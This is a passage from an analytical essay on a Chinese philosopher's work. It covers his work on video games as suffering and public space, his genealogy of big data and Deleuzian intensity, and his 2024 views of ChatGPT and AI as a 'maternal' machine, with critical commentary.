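That same spring, Jiang's *Little Nightmare in a Vast Cosmos* (2022) approached games through the experience of suffering in them. The paper belongs to media ecology, which studies media as environments that people live in, including the parts they don't notice. Jiang objects that early work on the ecology of games, represented mainly by Ian Bogost, focused so much on operating systems and their material workings that it lost sight of the player as a subject. He had made nearly the same objection to Deleuzian film theory in 2019.

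The correction comes from Timothy Morton's "dark ecology". Morton rejects the picture of nature as something beautiful and separate that people could save from outside. Morton compares ecological awareness to a film noir in which the detective turns out to be the criminal, because people are already part of what is going wrong, and asks them to stay with the horror and sadness of this discovery. Morton had also written at length about ambience, the way a work surrounds its audience, partly through sounds with no visible source. "Ambience" is one of Jiang's keywords, and on this subject the nightmare paper is close to the 2016 work on ghostly sounds.

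Jiang's poetics of nightmare is an account of how games create a nightmarish atmosphere and an experience of suffering, and why this is a distinctive artistic power. He distinguishes "game feel" from "game experience". Game feel is the designers' term for the immediate sensation of control, such as how heavy a jump seems or how quickly a car responds to steering. A game can have excellent feel without having a lasting effect on players. For Jiang, experience involves the subject, and in the games he discusses it involves pain.

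The Chinese title, *庞大宇宙中的小小梦魇*, contains the Chinese name of the horror game *Little Nightmares* (2017), so the game is very probably one of his cases. The player controls Six, a tiny child in a yellow raincoat, trapped on a huge vessel where monstrous guests gorge themselves. Six can barely fight and mostly hides. From time to time she doubles over with hunger, and the player can only walk her towards food. At first she eats bread. Later a small, harmless creature offers her a sausage, and she eats the creature instead. By the end she has taken the power of the vessel's mistress and drains the life from the guests as she walks past them.

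*Little Nightmares* illustrates Morton's detective very neatly. The player starts as a victim of a world that devours everything and ends up devouring it, without having had a chance to refuse. The game can make players experience their own complicity, which few philosophical arguments do. But it contains no argument, and a player may come away with no more than a shudder. In the other paper, Jiang left to Socrates the question of whether players then think about it.

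### Games as a new public space

Two years later Jiang sounded more hopeful. According to Zhang, Jiang thinks games offer a richer and more varied medium for people to show who they are, realise themselves and interact, and are therefore becoming a new public space as traditional ones decline. This is Zhang's paraphrase, and Jiang does not develop the idea in his published answers.

One of those answers, about the soundscape of modern life, makes the claim harder to accept. In it, Jiang distinguishes landscape (风景) from spectacle (景观). A landscape is a place people belong to through their bodies and memories, and he mentions the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan's word for this attachment, "topophilia". Spectacle is Guy Debord's term for a society that has turned into images. Jiang says that society is becoming a spectacle of digital pictures, virtual spaces and codes manipulated by algorithms. Most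 games seem to be spectacle in this sense.

Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Constance Steinkuehler and Dmitri Williams argued in 2006 that online role-playing games worked much like pubs and cafés, places away from home and work where people of different backgrounds could meet. They found that such games were good at widening a player's social circle but less good at providing deep emotional support. In March 2020 Reporters Without Borders opened a library inside *Minecraft* containing journalism that governments had censored.

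But the makers of a game usually decide what counts as winning. *Paidia的消逝* (2024) ("The Disappearance of Paidia"), a paper from Tsinghua University, criticises commercial games on these grounds. It starts from the sociologist Roger Caillois, who placed games on a scale from *paidia*, free and spontaneous play, to *ludus*, play bound by rules. Video games are sold with the promise of paidia. The paper argues that their consumer design instead creates a field of control that multiplies players' desires and turns them into money, and that the language of play now serves to make both consumption and labour seductive.

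The owner also decides who may speak. In October 2019 Blizzard suspended a professional *Hearthstone* player for a year and withheld his prize money after he called for the liberation of Hong Kong in a post-match interview. Blizzard halved the suspension and restored the prize after protests, many from other players. States also set limits. Since September 2021 China has allowed people under 18 to play online games only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for one hour a day.

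Jiang's two positions are compatible if "public space" describes something that players may make of a game. His reading of Foucault suggests how, though he does not draw the connection himself. In that reading, governance had two elements, guidance of the soul and the relation between oneself and others. Socrates persuaded people by talking with them, and they could answer back. A designer's script cannot hold such a conversation, but other players can. The Blizzard protests are a modest example. Players argued with the company that owned the game, mostly outside the game itself, and got a penalty reduced, though Blizzard went on barring such statements from its official broadcasts.

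## Artificial intelligence, big data and human subjectivity

In his paper on video games, Jiang asked how people can think freely inside a system built to steer them. He asks much the same question about data in "AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine", published in ECNU's journal in March 2024 in a themed section on restarting the dialogue between technology and the humanities. In the subtitle, he calls for rethinking subjectivity, a person's capacity to think, judge and act for themselves.

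Jiang starts from generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images or video. Since big data made these systems possible, he thinks a genealogy of big data will help to explain what they are and where they are heading. A genealogy, in the sense Foucault took from Nietzsche, traces how something came about, partly to show that it could have developed differently. Jiang traces the histories of data and of intensity, and describes both as declines.

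### From intensive data to the data deluge

The history of data runs from "intensive data" (强度性数据) to big data, and from the "fourth paradigm" to the "data deluge". Jiang suggests that this may be more than quantity turning into quality. He says that the original intensity of data has been fading and that human subjectivity has been disappearing in the face of data.

The phrase "fourth paradigm" comes from Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In a talk in January 2007, Gray said that scientists had begun by describing nature, then built theories such as Newton's laws, and later added computer simulation. In the fourth stage, instruments produce so much data that software has to collect and sort it before a scientist looks at it. Gray called this "data-intensive" science. Chinese writers usually translate "intensive" here as 密集型, which is also used in the Chinese for "labour-intensive".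 Jiang uses 强度, the Chinese word for Deleuze's "intensity", so "intensive data" may be a deliberate contrast with Gray's term.

Johannes Kepler's work on Mars is an example of what intensive data could be. In the early 1600s, his best model of the planet's orbit missed Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Kepler trusted Brahe too much to ignore the gap, so he gave up the model and eventually arrived at the ellipse. The tiny discrepancy forced him to think, as signs do in Deleuze's book on Proust.

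In 2008, *Wired* published "The End of Theory", an article by its editor, Chris Anderson, with the phrase "data deluge" in its subtitle. In *Big Bro*, a review of a book by the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, Galloway remembers snickering at it. He describes its claim as being that people no longer needed models and principles to find the facts, because they could get the truth from the data alone. Anderson also thought people's motives could be ignored. "Who knows why people do what they do?" he wrote, and argued that it was enough to track and measure what they did.

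This indifference to reasons probably best explains why Jiang sees a loss of subjectivity. A bookseller who asks why a customer wants a book treats the customer as someone with reasons, whereas a recommendation system needs only the records of other people who bought it. More records improve the prediction without making the customer's reasons any more relevant. One of Jiang's keywords is the "datafied subject". Deleuze, in his essay on control, had called such people "dividuals", individuals broken up into samples and data.

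Generative AI gives Anderson's claim more support than it had in 2008, since engineers never had to program a theory of grammar into ChatGPT. But most of the older data was clerical and less stirring than Kepler's. In *How We Became Our Data* (2019), the American philosopher Colin Koopman describes officials and psychologists fitting people into standard birth certificates and personality tests in the early twentieth century. He calls this form of power "infopower", which is close to Jiang's "information power" (信息权力). If Koopman is right, people were turning each other into data long before the data deluge, and Jiang's account of decline starts from data that was more stirring than most.

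### From creative force to electric power

In the parallel history, intensity begins as a creative force. Classical physics then turns it into a measurable force, and the control society finally tames it into electric power. Jiang draws here on Deleuze and the French philosopher Tristan Garcia.

The first two stages are familiar from Deleuze. In *Difference and Repetition*, differences of intensity produce things and then disappear beneath what they have produced. A measurement records the product. When a physicist expresses a force as ten newtons, these are ten of the same unit, and the number doesn't show what the force could bring about.

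The theme of electricity comes from Garcia. In *The Life Intense* (2016), he describes the "electric kiss", an eighteenth-century entertainment in which an electrified young woman gave a shock to any man who tried to kiss her. Electricity seemed to restore to nature the excitement that Newton's physics had removed, and people began to want equally exciting lives. Garcia traces this ideal from the libertine through the Romantic to the rock musician. The ideal defeats itself because any thrill becomes routine and the next one has to be stronger.

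Jiang calls the last stage 电力, the word for the electric power that a utility supplies and meters, so he seems to be thinking of electricity more as a supply than as a shock. His history differs somewhat from that of Deleuze, whose essay on control assigned machines that run on energy to the earlier, disciplinary society of factories and prisons, and computers to the society of control. Garcia and Deleuze are also hard to combine. Erkan (2020), in *Tristan Garcia’s Electric Ontology*, says that a machine is always more than its parts for Deleuze and always less for Garcia, and warns against simple comparisons of the two. Deleuze therefore gives more reason than Garcia to hope that connecting people and machines will produce something new.

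It is also doubtful that measuring an intensity destroys it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that a heat engine can do work only where there is a difference in temperature, and engineers who measured that difference could make better use of it. Training a language model works in a similar way. The program predicts the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and uses the error to adjust the model. As the predictions improve, the errors shrink and so do the adjustments. By Deleuze's standard this error looks like an intensity, because it is a difference that produces change and is used up in doing so.

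Jiang could reply that nobody undergoes this change, and that he is worried about people. That is a good reply, but it separates his history of intensity from his history of subjectivity. If intensity can grow inside machines while subjectivity declines outside them, reviving intensity would not be enough to bring the subject back.

### Death intensity and three ways out

Jiang concludes that since the affirmative intensity of life can hardly make progress, perhaps people should look for a way out through the negative intensity of death. This is probably because companies profit from liveliness. Someone who creates, connects and experiments online produces more data than someone who does nothing, and a company can use that data to sell that person more experiences. In the Kierkegaard paper, Jiang had already preferred absolute negation to Deleuze's subtraction.

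*Anti-Oedipus* suggests a meaning for "death intensity". Deleuze and Guattari say there that every intensity starts from zero and carries an experience of death within it, because a real change ends some way of feeling or living. People often describe their own bereavement or religious conversion in these terms. The phrase cannot sensibly mean literal dying, which would leave no subject to save. Jiang names three routes, which he calls related but different: Garcia's speculative realism, Deleuze's body without organs and Foucault's lethal machines. He says only that they "seem" (似乎) to open a way.

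Speculative realism is a loose movement, named after a 2007 workshop in London, whose members deny that philosophers can speak only of the world as it appears to human beings. In *Form and Object* (2011), Garcia develops a version in which every thing, however trivial, has the same standing as any other. This is a strange way to rescue human subjectivity, since it gives people the same standing as objects and requires them to stop treating human experience as the measure of everything. *The Life Intense* is more helpful because it contains advice that a person could try to follow. Garcia advises people to let thinking and living resist each other, so that they neither chase stimulation forever nor wait for a wisdom that would end all agitation.

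Following the idea of the body without organs, people would loosen the habits from which a company builds their profile. They might ignore recommendations for a month, or take up something that nothing in their history predicts. Deleuze and Guattari's advice, which includes a warning against going too far, is the most practical of the three. It is also the least deathly, because in *Anti-Oedipus* the experience of death occurs within life and for its sake, and new intensities rise from the zero. Jiang's objection to subtraction, that it ends in affirming life again, therefore applies to the body without organs too.

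The meaning of "lethal machines" (致命机器) is less clear, because the phrase is not one of Foucault's usual terms. The idea could come from his 1963 book on the writer Raymond Roussel, in whose novel *Locus Solus* a scientist makes corpses re-enact the decisive moments of their lives. It could also come from "Lives of Infamous Men" (1977), Foucault's essay on obscure people of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who are known only from a few lines in a petition or a police file. Foucault was shaken by the intensity of those lines, which exist because the people in them had come into conflict with the power that destroyed them.

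The essay fits Jiang's argument well, whether or not he had it in mind. A police file is data, and it can still affect a reader. But the infamous people in the files did not choose their fate, and only a reader centuries later felt the effect. For living people to use this approach, they would have to read records as the remains of somebody's life, which is easier for historians than for the people in the records.

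None of this would be much use to someone whose job application is about to go through screening software. Companies can also absorb refusal more easily than Jiang's contrast between life and death suggests, because they keep data on customers who leave and send them offers to return. Jiang's "perhaps" and "seem" are appropriate, since he offers directions for thought and the only instructions come from Deleuze and Guattari.

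### ChatGPT as a partner in questioning

Jiang was more encouraging in Zhang's interview of 4 August 2024. Zhang reminded him of a 2023 remark that ChatGPT could stimulate people's ability to ask questions, and that their thinking is alive as long as they can still ask in different and open ways. Zhang then asked how thinking could stay independent and original once people were used to ChatGPT's help.

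Jiang answered that philosophy has always been questioning. People reach agreement and understand each other by asking questions, he said, and in this respect he called ChatGPT a "healthy" medium. He expected the dialogue to continue with later systems and mentioned Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had announced that February. He saw a problem when people decide that AI is original and "lie flat" (躺平), a popular Chinese expression for giving up the struggle. He said the fault is then theirs, because they invented a good tool and failed to use it well.

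He also warned that AI may develop far faster than people imagine, until they can no longer talk with it as equals. For the moment, he saw healthy competition between people and AI. He wanted people to stay free and original by continuing to talk with AI, to reach a cooperative symbiosis with it, and to keep control of the future. He described himself as rather pessimistic about technology but hopeful about humanity's future.

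Jiang's criticism of users seems unfair in light of his own theory. If data systems weaken subjectivity, as he argued in March, then a person who lets ChatGPT do the thinking is partly a victim of those systems. A fairer view is that users share responsibility with the companies that design the tool, some of which benefit when customers depend on it.

The part about evenly matched dialogue has dated quickly. The mathematician E Weinan of Peking University told *Guangming Daily* in November 2026 that AI had recently solved some classic, very difficult mathematical problems and was now in large part more capable than many mathematicians. In mathematics at least, people can no longer assume that only they are original, and the competition Jiang described in 2024 has become much less equal. His emphasis on questions has held up better. E said in the same interview that scientists must never hand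 over the ability to find and define problems to AI, though this advice about what people should keep for themselves does not show that AI cannot do it.

### The exploiting machine and the mother

When Zhang asked how people should face the power of AI, Jiang first said that AI is still tied to the apparatuses of capitalism and that it alienates and exploits people. He described big data as a machine too, perhaps an even stronger one. He then offered a more hopeful view based on "maternity" (母性), an idea he takes from feminist philosophers. He said people fear AI partly because they project a male-centred image onto it and see an enemy, a flood or a wild beast. He asked why AI could not be like a mother, who accepts her children and carries many possibilities within her. Human beings might be born again from it. The birth might hurt, since every baby comes out crying, but it could be a new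 beginning. He said that because of this idea he had begun to feel somewhat more optimistic about AI that year.

The flood is an awkward example for Jiang because his own paper five months earlier had described a data deluge (数据洪水, literally "data flood"). But he does not seem to have changed his mind between the two. *AI作为孕育机器* ("AI as Machine of Birth"), his paper on the maternal image, appeared in the first 2024 issue of a journal on humanities education, so he was working on the images of the exploiting machine and the mother at about the same time.

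In that paper, Jiang says that Western philosophers have neglected birth, although it is as much a part of human finitude as death is. (Hannah Arendt, who made birth the basis of political freedom, is the main exception.) Drawing on recent books by Anne O'Byrne and Luce Irigaray, he distinguishes three ways of thinking about birth. The first, which he connects with Heidegger, treats birth as groundless because it just happens to a person. The second, held by philosophers of life, treats it as unending creation. The third is Irigaray's view that birth opens an interval between the child and the mother's body. Jiang finds all three in current research on artificial life, along with the danger of "prefabricated life" (预制生命), presumably a life whose makers have decided in advance what it will be. He suggests that people might reawaken their subjectivity by reviving the inner experience of the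 trauma of birth.

Nobody remembers being born, so this revival has to be an act of imagination, but it connects the two 2024 papers. Birth completely ends one form of existence and begins another, so it is a better model than death for a break that someone survives.

Jiang's pictures of AI as a mother and as an exploiting machine are compatible if the machine describes AI as companies now own and run it, and the mother describes what it might become. His wording supports this reading, since he says that AI is "still" (依旧) bound up with capitalism and calls the maternal mechanism a subject for future research. But it is difficult to get from one to the other, because a new picture of AI does not change who owns the data or who profits. It could even help the owners, since a company can make a lot of money from a chatbot that its customers find warm and accepting.

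Feminists have also given reasons to distrust the image. In "Wages Against Housework" (1975), Silvia Federici argued that employers benefit from women's care for their families but pay nothing for it, because people regard it as love. Motherhood can therefore involve exploitation. The image also reverses the order of events. People wrote the texts from which generative AI learned, so they have at least as good a claim to be called the parent.

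Jiang could answer some of this with Irigaray's idea of the interval. A child becomes a person in their own right only by separating from the mother, so a mother who never let go would be controlling the child. The test of a maternal AI would then be whether people can leave it and do more by themselves than they could before. An AI tutor that students eventually no longer need would pass, while an AI companion designed to keep a lonely person talking every night would fail. Jiang does not propose this test, but without something like it he has no way to distinguish a maternal AI from a controlling one.

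In the interview and his accounts of the two papers, he discusses neither technical alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) nor regulation. He comes closest to both when he expresses the hope that people will keep control of the future, but he does not say how they would do it.

Jiang's known remarks on AI all date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the advances that E had in mind. He has continued to publish, including an essay on *Anora* in 2025 and a paper on the body and digital media in March 2026, but these are poor evidence of whether he is still more hopeful about AI. On 18 October 2026 Fudan University held a forum on AI and the revival of philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are. According to the news site The Paper, Sun Zhouxing spoke there about a digital nihilism that reduces the experience of life to data, and Wu Xiaoming argued that AI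 can exceed people in particular abilities without exceeding human existence as a whole, which has to be understood in terms of its mortality. Both positions are close to Jiang's of 2024, but it is unclear whether he was among the forty scholars who attended.
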